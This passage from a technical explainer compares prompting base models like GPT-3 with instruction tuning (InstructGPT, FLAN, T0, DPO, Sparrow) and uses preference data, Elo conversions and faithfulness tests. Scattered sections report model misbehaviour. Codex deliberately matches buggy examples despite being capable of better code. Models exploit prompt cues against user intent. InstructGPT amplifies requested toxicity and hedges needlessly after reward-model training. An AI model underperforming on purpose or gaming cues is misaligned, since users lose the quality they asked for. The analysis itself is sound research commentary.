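\text{objective}(\phi) = {} & E_{(x,y) \sim D_{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi}}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] \\
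& + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[ \log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x) \right]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the average reward $R(x, y)$ over customers' prompts and the model's answers to them. The second is the average log-probability of ordinary pretraining text, which GPT-3 was originally trained to maximize. This term keeps the model good at predicting web text while it learns to follow instructions. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives plain PPO. For the PPO-ptx models, usually called InstructGPT, OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote.

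OpenAI found that a stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, though both hold the model near its starting point. With the penalty measured against the original pretrained model, the drops in benchmark scores remained even when $\beta$ was 100 times its usual value, and the reward-model score fell sharply. This is likely because the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to labelers' preferences.

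### FLAN and T0

Academic datasets are a cheaper source of demonstrations because they already contain questions with correct answers. Researchers only need to reword each item as an instruction. Two groups did this in 2021, using supervised fine-tuning and no human rankings.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gathered 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. Up to three of these turned the task around, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. They put each item into a randomly chosen template, using at most 30,000 items from any dataset. For classification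 tasks they added a list of the permitted answers. They then fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on the resulting examples and called it FLAN.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by giving it types of task it had not seen in training. For instance, the model tested on inference had not been trained on any inference datasets. With instruction prompts, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although this figure uses the template that did best on development data where such data existed.

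"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. One variant was trained without instructions, so a translation example had only the input "The dog runs." and the output "Le chien court." Another variant had the task and dataset names before each input. Both did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the model trained with instructions such as "Please translate this sentence to French". The comparison is a little unfair to the first variant, because the test prompts contained instructions and its training data didn't. The second variant is better evidence that instructions matter, because it did worse even when the test prompts also used task and dataset names.

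Fine-tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may use up a small model's capacity.

That limit does not hold for every model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reports large gains for T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. T0 was built from T5, whose architecture, unlike GPT-3's, has a separate component for reading the input. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not trained on, despite being about 16 times smaller.

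The T0 project got its variety of wording from 36 volunteers at 24 institutions, who wrote templates with a purpose-built tool described in *PromptSource* (2022). A template for an inference task might read "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with yes, maybe and no as the possible answers. The volunteers produced 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, and T0's training and tests used 62 of those datasets. Training with more templates per dataset raised the typical score on unseen tasks and reduced the differences in score between wordings. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the sensitivity to phrasing that makes base models harder to prompt.

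The FLAN and T0 collections contain many wordings of a fairly small range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic datasets favour tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This mismatch probably explains why GPT-3 fine-tuned on either collection did no better on customers' prompts than GPT-3 with a good prefix. T0 was also trained mainly on instruction prompts without solved examples, so it had less training than InstructGPT in working out a task from examples.

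### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is awkward to run because it needs a separate reward model, and the model in training must keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without either requirement.

They start from the same goal of maximising reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward $r(x, y)$, the model that achieves this goal has a known form:

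$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

It takes the probability of each answer under a reference model, normally the SFT model, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be solved for the reward:

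$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The pairwise loss for a reward model depends only on the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels out. Let $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has changed the reference model's probability for an answer. The loss is then

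$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -E\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate score. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and changes the model most when it ranks the two in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

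A gap of 1 again corresponds to a 73% preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of the preferred answer against the other must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to produce that gap. Whole answers have tiny probabilities that can easily change this much. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 10.5% is enough.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's at its best setting. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence that DPO matches PPO for training a general assistant is weaker. In the dialogue test, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the smaller base model they had used for DPO, so they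 used another method as a rough stand-in for PPO. They tested no model near the size of GPT-3. DPO also trains only on prompts with ranked answers, so it could not have used InstructGPT's 31,144 unranked prompts without further labelling.

### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one step in a longer process that developers call post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) groups the methods by what they contribute. SFT teaches the format of answers and the basics of following instructions. Preference-based fine-tuning, which includes RLHF and DPO, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. The newest addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, bases the reward on a check of the result, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The book's standard recipes include InstructGPT; Tülu 3,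 which brought verifiable rewards to instruction-following models; and DeepSeek R1, which used them on a larger scale to train reasoning. The book also covers on-policy distillation, in which a model generates text and learns from a teacher model's assessment of it.

Base models larger than GPT-3 still need some fine-tuning. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

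Lambert thinks RLHF carries over to new domains far better than SFT. SFT trains the model to reproduce particular answers token by token, while RLHF compares whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. He considers RLHF essential for the strongest models, though more expensive and harder to control. Verifiable rewards are unlikely to replace RLHF for most of what InstructGPT's customers asked for, because no automatic test can establish that a story about a frog is good.

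## Which method gives answers that people prefer?

OpenAI tested InstructGPT mainly by showing people answers from different models and asking which they preferred. They clearly preferred answers from the fine-tuned models. Adding a few-shot prefix to plain GPT-3 closed about half of the gap between it and InstructGPT. Models trained on human preferences also did better than prompted ones in later tests at DeepMind and Anthropic, but in an earlier DeepMind experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary web dialogue added nothing to a good prompt.

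### OpenAI's test on customers' prompts

The judges in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* came from the same team of labelers that produced the training data. They judged answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to that data. To rank the models, the researchers measured how often labelers preferred each model's answer to one from the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

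Plain GPT-3 came last. GPT-3 with the prefix did considerably better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with PPO did best. OpenAI also reported how often people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of particular other models. The last column gives the Elo gaps calculated from those rates, as explained below.

| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | Labelers preferred InstructGPT | Elo gap |
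|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 301 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71 ± 4% | 156 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 176 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN data | 78 ± 4% | 220 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 data | 79 ± 4% | 230 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

People also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters) to those from GPT-3 (175 billion), even when GPT-3 had the prefix. This doesn't mean that the small model knew as much. Many of the prompts were everyday writing requests, and a test of quiz questions might have come out differently.

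### How much of the gap did the prefix close?

Preference rates are awkward to compare by subtraction, because a model needs a much smaller improvement to go from 50% to 60% than from 89% to 99%. The Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings, deals with this. Anthropic used it for language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a judge prefers A's answer is

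$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the same curve that OpenAI's reward model uses, in different units. A gap of 174 Elo points corresponds to a gap of 1 in the reward model's score, or a preference rate of 73%. Solving for the gap gives

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

InstructGPT's odds of being preferred to plain GPT-3 are 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67, which gives a gap of 301 points. Against GPT-3 with the prefix, its odds are 0.71/0.29 ≈ 2.45 and the gap is 156 points. So the prefix seems to have raised GPT-3 by 145 points, or 48% of the distance to InstructGPT. By this estimate, labelers comparing GPT-3 with and without the prefix would have chosen the prefixed version about 70% of the time.

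If the two published margins are independent, the 48% share could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. The share also depends on the scale used. In percentage points, the prefix cut InstructGPT's lead over an even split from 35 to 21, a reduction of 40%.

The conversion also assumes that the two rates come from comparable prompts and judges, that ties are rare or split evenly, and that a single number can describe how good each model is. The last assumption is doubtful. Anthropic's researchers warn that Elo scores may not be transitive, because they reduce many pairwise comparisons to one scale, and OpenAI's figures contain an example. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time and the FLAN version of GPT-3 to the SFT model 29.8% of the time, which puts InstructGPT 176 points above the SFT model and the FLAN version 149 points below it. That 325-point gap predicts that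 labelers would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 87% of comparisons, but they did so in 78%. For the T0 version, the same calculation predicts 88%, and the actual figure was 79%.

In both cases, adding up gaps through an intermediate model overstated the direct gap by about half. If the same is true of prefixed GPT-3, the prefix added more than 145 points in a direct comparison with plain GPT-3. "Roughly half the distance" is about as precise an estimate as the data allow, and it may understate the prefix's effect.

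In the table, InstructGPT beat the SFT model about as often as it beat prefixed GPT-3 (73.4% and 71% of the time), which suggests that the SFT model and prefixed GPT-3 were about equal. Yet the SFT model ranked ahead of prefixed GPT-3 overall, where the SFT model was the common opponent. These results hardly contradict each other, because the difference between the two percentages is well within the margin of error. But the benefit of demonstrations alone over a good prefix is less certain than the benefit of the whole procedure.

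### A million academic examples

OpenAI also tested whether instruction data from elsewhere would do as well as its own. It fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on FLAN data and another on T0 data, but both only matched prefixed GPT-3 and lost to the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues describe them at one point as slightly worse than the SFT model. That seems to understate the gap, since labelers preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model in only 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version in only 26.8%. The SFT model was fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts, compared with a million examples for each of the other two.

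This is surprising given how well Google's own FLAN model did on academic tasks. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN only an instruction, and it beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10 datasets. It won by a large margin on several, including BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC, a set of school science questions. FLAN did less well on translation, where it beat GPT-3 in all six tests when GPT-3 had no examples but lost to few-shot GPT-3 in most of them.

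FLAN and GPT-3 have different base models, which could explain part of the gap. A cleaner comparison is between FLAN and the model Google built it from. FLAN with only an instruction generally did as well as or better than its base model with examples on tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection.

So training on academic datasets made solved examples unnecessary for many academic tasks, but on customers' prompts it helped no more than a prefix did. This is probably mainly because academic datasets contain little of the open-ended writing and brainstorming that customers mostly wanted. Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning carries over better when the training tasks are varied. As they increased the number of kinds of task in the training data from one to seven, average scores on unseen kinds rose and showed no sign of levelling off. Fine-tuning helped much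 less on tasks written as unfinished sentences, such as choosing a plausible ending. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks, presumably because a base model can already continue sentences.

The two kinds of test also reward different answers. On BoolQ, a correct "yes" earns full marks, but a labeler comparing it with a sentence of explanation will probably choose the explanation. A model that has learned from many one-word answers is therefore at a disadvantage with labelers, even when it has understood the question.

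### Fine-tuning Gopher on web dialogue

People do not always prefer a fine-tuned model's answers to those of a model that is only prompted. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) used a dialogue prompt to turn Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, into a conversational assistant. They then fine-tuned a second copy on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and gave it the same prompt. In 1,400 ratings, people showed no preference for the fine-tuned copy.

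With 1,400 independent ratings, the margin of error is less than 3 percentage points, so the sample was large enough to detect a moderate difference. An advantage as large as InstructGPT's, which was preferred to prefixed GPT-3 71% of the time, would have been clear.

This is probably because the dialogue came from the web and wasn't written to show how a good assistant answers. A dialogue prompt already makes the model likely to continue a conversation. Training on web conversations has the same effect, but does little to make helpful replies more likely than the replies people usually get online. OpenAI's demonstrations were answers that labelers had written to be good. Judging by their average lengths, the demonstrations and their prompts totaled about 6 million tokens. Gopher's dialogue data was more than 800 times larger, but training on it achieved less.

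The experiments also differed in design. Both copies of Gopher had the prompt, so that experiment measured what fine-tuning adds to a prompt. It did not test whether fine-tuning on web dialogue alone could be a passable substitute for the prompt. OpenAI compared a fine-tuned model without a prefix to a base model with one.

### Sparrow and Anthropic's assistants

DeepMind later got a different result with better data. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, and a dialogue prompt they had revised in response to the model's behaviour. People read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several replies. They also tried to make the model break specific rules, such as one against claiming to have feelings. The researchers used both kinds of judgement to train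 Sparrow by reinforcement learning.

Raters preferred Sparrow to Chinchilla with only a prompt, and to versions that relied only on supervised fine-tuning or on reranking, which means generating several replies and using reward models to pick one. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow answered a factual question with evidence from a web search, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time, significantly more often than for the prompted baselines.

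Sparrow's preference rates are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's, because Glaese and colleagues compared each model with two prompted baselines at once, one that always searched the web and one that never did. A model no better than the baselines would win a third of these three-way comparisons, rather than the half it would win against a single baseline. If the two baselines are equally good and the usual choice model holds, winning half of the three-way comparisons corresponds to beating each baseline one-on-one 67% of the time.

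The Gopher experiment and Sparrow both kept their prompts, so in both cases DeepMind measured what training adds to prompting. Training on web dialogue added nothing in the Gopher experiment, while training on human judgements collected for the purpose added a good deal in Sparrow. The data are the most obvious cause of the difference, but not the only possible one, because the two projects used different base models and Sparrow could also choose when to search.

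Anthropic compared models with 52 billion parameters by having crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies at each turn. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models to a context-distilled model, which is a base model fine-tuned to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Anthropic found that the context-distilled model performed much like the prompted base model.

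Anthropic gives a rough idea of the size of the advantage. It also had the distilled model write 64 replies to each message and showed the crowdworker the one that a preference model, Anthropic's version of a reward model, scored highest. The best RLHF models did about as well or better with a single reply. Anthropic calls this comparison heuristic because the two experiments used different data and settings. In another test, crowdworkers preferred an RLHF model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Anthropic urges caution about this result because many of the writers' questions were easy and the model's reply was the median of 17 attempts by preference-model score.

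The quality of the preference data affected the outcome here too. Anthropic trained two models with the same settings and the same number of human comparisons. The first model's comparisons were all between replies from early models, while two-thirds of the second's involved replies from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

Prompting did outperform RLHF on one Anthropic test, though the test did not measure human preference. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, a prompt with a couple of coding examples improved a base model slightly more than RLHF did. The RLHF data lacked relevant examples because Anthropic's crowdworkers had supplied almost no conversations about code. The FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3 also lacked relevant training data for customers' prompts.

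### Was OpenAI's comparison fair?

OpenAI searched only briefly for a prefix, but InstructGPT would probably still have won if the search had been longer. To match InstructGPT, a better prefix would have had to add another 156 Elo points, slightly more than the chosen prefix seems to have added over no prefix. Rewording one general-purpose text seems very unlikely to have added that much.

The test prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions. OpenAI repeated the evaluation on prompts written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

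A more serious concern is that the PPO models were trained directly to raise the reward model's score, and the reward model had learned from the same team of labelers that judged the final comparison. InstructGPT's rivals had some help from the reward model too, because OpenAI used it to select the prefix, the SFT model and the FLAN and T0 models, but they weren't trained to raise its score. This doesn't matter if the question is which method produces answers these labelers like, but it is a reason not to treat 71% as a measure of general quality, just as FLAN's scores on academic tasks are weak evidence of its value to OpenAI's customers.

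InstructGPT's advantage owes little to the particular tastes of the labelers who produced its training data. To test this, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of that data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. The new labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original team. Reward models were only about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had not trained on.

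The second group came from the same suppliers, however, and also had to guess what customers wanted. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's customers were also an unusual group, because they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

Anthropic avoided part of this problem by having the person who wrote each message judge the replies. These people were crowdworkers doing a paid task, and they may not have needed the answers. In a sample of 320 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

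## Which method follows the user's intent more faithfully?

People may prefer an answer because it is clear or thorough, even if it breaks a limit the user set. OpenAI therefore asked labelers separate yes-or-no questions about each answer. The labelers judged that InstructGPT followed instructions more closely than plain GPT-3. But InstructGPT also obeyed harmful instructions more fully, accepted false premises and hedged when a plain answer was available.

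### Labelers' yes-or-no judgements

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers marked whether each answer attempted the right task, followed any explicit constraints, contained invented information, and suited a customer assistant. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on all four. Constraints matter a good deal in practice, since about a quarter of the prompts used to train the reward model contained one, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

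Labelers checked for made-up information in closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a text in the prompt. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these tasks and InstructGPT in 21%. This is probably one of the more reliable judgements, because a labeler can check the answer against the text. OpenAI pooled models of different sizes when reporting yes-or-no judgements, so these rates probably don't describe the 175-billion-parameter models alone.

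The judgements also overlap, because a model that misses the task often invents things as well. For example, when asked for two bullet points of evidence from a news passage about jobs, GPT-3 instead continued the passage, inventing unemployment figures and a quotation from an economist. A prefix would prevent some of this by making GPT-3 attempt the task, even if it didn't otherwise make GPT-3 less likely to invent facts. The drop from 41% to 21% may therefore overstate fine-tuning's advantage over a good prompt.

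InstructGPT's answer to the same prompt shows that a model can meet the stated constraints and still be unfaithful. The user wanted each bullet point to have a dash, an initial capital and a full stop, and InstructGPT supplied all three. But its first point says that recent job gains were greater than in prior months, whereas the passage says that gains had slowed. Even the labeler's demonstration misstates an earlier figure for jobless claims, giving 860,000 instead of the passage's 866,000.

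InstructGPT learned from both demonstrations and rankings, so its lead over GPT-3 doesn't show which helped more. Two reading tests, QuAC and SQuADv2, offer some indirect evidence. They require a model to answer from a given text or say that the text doesn't contain the answer. With no worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 45.2 on QuAC, GPT-3 42.6 and InstructGPT 41.6. On SQuADv2, GPT-3 scored 64.3, InstructGPT 59.9 and the SFT model 57.7. Neither fine-tuned model beat the other, or GPT-3, on both tests.

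These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they penalise paraphrase. When asked what Ruth Bader Ginsburg had told her granddaughter, GPT-3 copied the sentence from the obituary, while InstructGPT described her statement as a plea to the president. InstructGPT's answer would have lost points on such a test even though the gist is right.

Fine-tuning also failed to help with one narrow editing task, removing offensive words from a sentence in response to written feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the largest GPT-3 was 38.5% accurate and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, each with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the difference could be chance. The paper probably tested the commercial InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

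### What solved examples leave unclear

A base model can copy the mistakes in its examples as well as their length. Suppose a shop owner pastes in three cheerful product descriptions to get a fourth, and all three misspell "waterproof". The owner may want the same tone but not the misspelling, and a base model can't reliably infer which to copy.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* with Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex was still trained to predict the next token, so it counts as a base model here, though a specialised one.

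The researchers took 30 problems from HumanEval, the set of Python exercises, and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. One function is supposed to list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. The buggy version works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet named is closer to the Sun.

Codex then attempted 158 problems. Some prompts began with three correct solutions to other problems, some with three buggy solutions, and some with no solutions at all. The results were:

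- Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, so it was capable of better.
- The gap grew with model size.
- A comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.
- With no examples, Codex still wrote significantly worse code than it could.

A model that continues documents should behave this way. Careless code on GitHub tends to appear near more careless code, so after three bugs a fourth is a reasonable prediction. A larger model should be better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why the gap grew.

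Another possible explanation is that buggy prompts are unfamiliar and confuse the model. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of mistake. Their claim that Codex is misaligned also requires that Codex can tell when a user wants correct code. They assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction.

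The result seems at odds with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels in the examples lower scores on classification tasks by only a few points. The results probably differ because a label such as "negative" mostly shows which answers are possible, whereas a whole function also shows how carefully its author works. The sample answers in a prefix for open-ended requests are more like whole functions, so a developer should check them for mistakes as well as format.

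Demonstrations for fine-tuning can contain errors too. Chen and colleagues point out that most people find it very hard to write code without bugs, and suggest filtering the training code automatically. They also propose RLHF, with automated tests to help the labelers.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a related problem in later code models. Pretraining pushes a model to perform well while alignment restricts it, and this tension can lead the model to exploit cues in the prompt against the user's intention. Exploiting cues is different from copying bugs, so the paper doesn't settle whether newer models would repeat Codex's behaviour.

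### Obeying harmful instructions

A model that follows instructions better will also follow bad ones better. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models 5,000 sentence openings to complete, ranging from innocuous to very toxic. Sometimes they added an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and sometimes one to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic detector scored the results, with higher scores for more toxic text. The averages for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

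| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

GPT-3's score differed by 0.052 between the respectful and offensive instructions, while InstructGPT's differed by 0.204, about four times as much. Most of InstructGPT's difference was in the harmful direction. Compared with no instruction, the offensive one raised its score by 0.166 and the respectful one lowered it by 0.038.

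The SFT model's scores differed by 0.057, only slightly more than GPT-3's. On this test, then, the model's responsiveness to instructions came mainly from preference-based fine-tuning. The SFT model's low toxicity isn't clear evidence of good behaviour either. Labelers rated its completions the least toxic but also the least plausible, and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues think this could mean that the completions were very short or degenerate.

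The respectful instruction, which asked the model to be unbiased, made InstructGPT more biased as measured by CrowS-Pairs, a test made up of pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's name. A model with no preference between the two sentences would have an entropy of 1 bit, and lower values mean a stronger preference. The instruction lowered InstructGPT's average entropy from 0.413 to 0.243, and GPT-3's from 0.410 to 0.362. This measure is crude because it counts any strong preference as bias, whether or not it follows a stereotype.

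Whether an offensive completion is a failure depends on how faithfulness is defined. A user who asked for offensive text got what they requested, and might have a good reason for wanting it, such as training a toxicity detector. OpenAI let InstructGPT comply with such requests because it had prioritized helpfulness in training. It acknowledged that this could make the models easier to misuse and said the models would have to learn to refuse some instructions. Teaching a model to refuse can also make it less faithful, since it might start turning down innocent requests.

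### False premises, hedging and multiple constraints

InstructGPT makes some mistakes that are not simply left over from pretraining. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer but many theories. It wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, and it left the matter to each individual. GPT-3 did no better. It wrote that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment, then made up further questions and answers, one of which mentions smelly feet. GPT-3 was given no prefix here, so the example doesn't show what it could do with one.

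The instructions for the final evaluations cover questions with false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, which she never did, the answer should reject the premise rather than say that the matter isn't totally clear. InstructGPT's answer about socks makes almost exactly the mistake that labelers were supposed to mark down. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen too few false premises in training.

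Someone writing a few-shot prompt can deal with false premises more directly. One of the paper's sample prompts for GPT-3 mixes ordinary questions with questions about made-up words such as "torsalplexity", each answered with a question mark. These examples show the model how to respond to nonsense, but only if the prompt's author thinks to include them.

InstructGPT also produced answers that hedged too much. Its answer about what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed began by stating that no accurate prediction was possible, then listed factors such as what the pumpkin is made of, and mentioned only at the end that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin. A reader might well prefer this to GPT-3's answer, which stated that pumpkins are strong magnets. The likely cause of the hedging is that OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the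 reward model learned to favour cautious wording in general. InstructGPT's answers about socks, pumpkins and stealing from a grocery store all begin with "There is no", which looks like a learned pattern, although the researchers picked these prompts to illustrate particular behaviours.

The third weakness is with several constraints at once, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Even a fairly accurate model would struggle with this. Each film has to meet two conditions, so a perfect list needs twenty correct facts. If the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole list is right with probability

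$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Fine-tuning to follow instructions did not create this problem, since Codex had it without such training. When Chen and colleagues asked Codex for functions that applied several simple operations to a piece of text, such as making it lowercase and then reversing the word order, each extra operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of roughly two to three.

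Ouyang and colleagues thought that training on prompts designed to make the model accept false premises or hedge could greatly reduce both behaviors. They made no such prediction about its difficulty in following multiple constraints.

### Whose intent did OpenAI measure?

Labelers had to guess what customers wanted, which was sometimes nearly impossible. The paper's sample prompts, which researchers modelled on real ones, include "start with where" and "I like to play Call of Duty" repeated four times. OpenAI told labelers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, so the training data contained few examples of how to handle them.

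The labelers' agreement rate of about 73% gives a rough idea of how accurate they were. Suppose that every comparison had one right answer and that labelers made mistakes independently. Each labeler would then be right about 84% of the time, because two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If labelers all misread a customer in the same way, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong. OpenAI may have encouraged such shared errors by telling labelers, in borderline cases, to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

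OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness before truthfulness when they judged training data, so some of InstructGPT's fabrications may reflect what OpenAI chose to reward rather than a limit of fine-tuning. Even in the final evaluations, where truthfulness came first, OpenAI told labelers to choose a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one when the stakes were low.

It is also not always clear whose intent should count. A customer building an app might want a model that keeps people on the platform for as long as possible, while its users might not. Labelers couldn't see where an answer would be used. OpenAI also warns against simply following the average labeler when a text mainly affects a minority group, whose own preferences should carry more weight.

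Few-shot prompting has an advantage here because the user can write the examples. A user who wants a sarcastic chatbot can show the model three sarcastic replies, even if the labelers who provide fine-tuning data tend to dislike sarcasm.

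## What happens when a prompt written for GPT-3 is given to an aligned model?

When OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model in January 2022, many customers already had prompts written for GPT-3. Most of those prompts probably kept working. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and solved examples in the prompt raised InstructGPT's scores on academic tests. The clearest sign of a mismatch is on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where advice that made GPT-3 usefully cautious also made the largest aligned models lose many of their good answers.

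### How customers wrote for each model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives sample prompts in the style of each group of customers. Some tasks appear in both lists in different forms:

| Task | Written for GPT-3 | Written for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a text to a child | "My second grader asked me what this passage means", the text, then a claim to have rephrased it for him | "Summarize this for a second-grade student:", then the text |
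| Pull information out of a text | "Text:", the text, then "Keywords:" | A request to extract all the place names from an article |
| Write fiction | The opening of a scene, which breaks off mid-sentence | A request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Suggest ideas | The heading "indie movie ideas" and two sample ideas | "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" |

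The customer may have invented the second grader in the prompt. The story is meant to make a simple paraphrase the natural next piece of text, and the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark so that GPT-3 starts the paraphrase at once. Other GPT-3 prompts use similar devices. One gives research notes, asks for a high school essay and ends with a row of equals signs to mark where the essay should begin. Another is an outline of an essay on John von Neumann that stops at the letter B.

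The InstructGPT and GPT-3 prompt lists overlap a good deal. Both include labelled tweets and a conversation with a friendly AI assistant that stops where the assistant should reply. The GPT-3 list includes a few bare requests, such as "Name some rare gems". Ouyang and colleagues say only that the GPT-3 prompts are generally less like instructions.

### Rewriting a prompt as an instruction

One of the GPT-3 prompts is an unfinished list:

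```
Baby name ideas for a boy:
1. Alfred
2. Theo
3.
```

A version for an aligned model might be:

```
Suggest ten names for a baby boy, one per line.
I like short, old-fashioned names such as Alfred and Theo.
Leave those two out.
```

GPT-3 needed the heading to make the prompt look like a web page of baby names, but an aligned model can treat the heading as a request and respond to it directly.

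The new version omits the "3.", which cued GPT-3 to continue with a name rather than, say, a paragraph about choosing names. An aligned model might reasonably read the "3." as a request for a single name or for the rest of the list, so the new version specifies how many names to write. GPT-3's prompt had no such number, and its list would have continued until the model happened to end it or the software cut it off.

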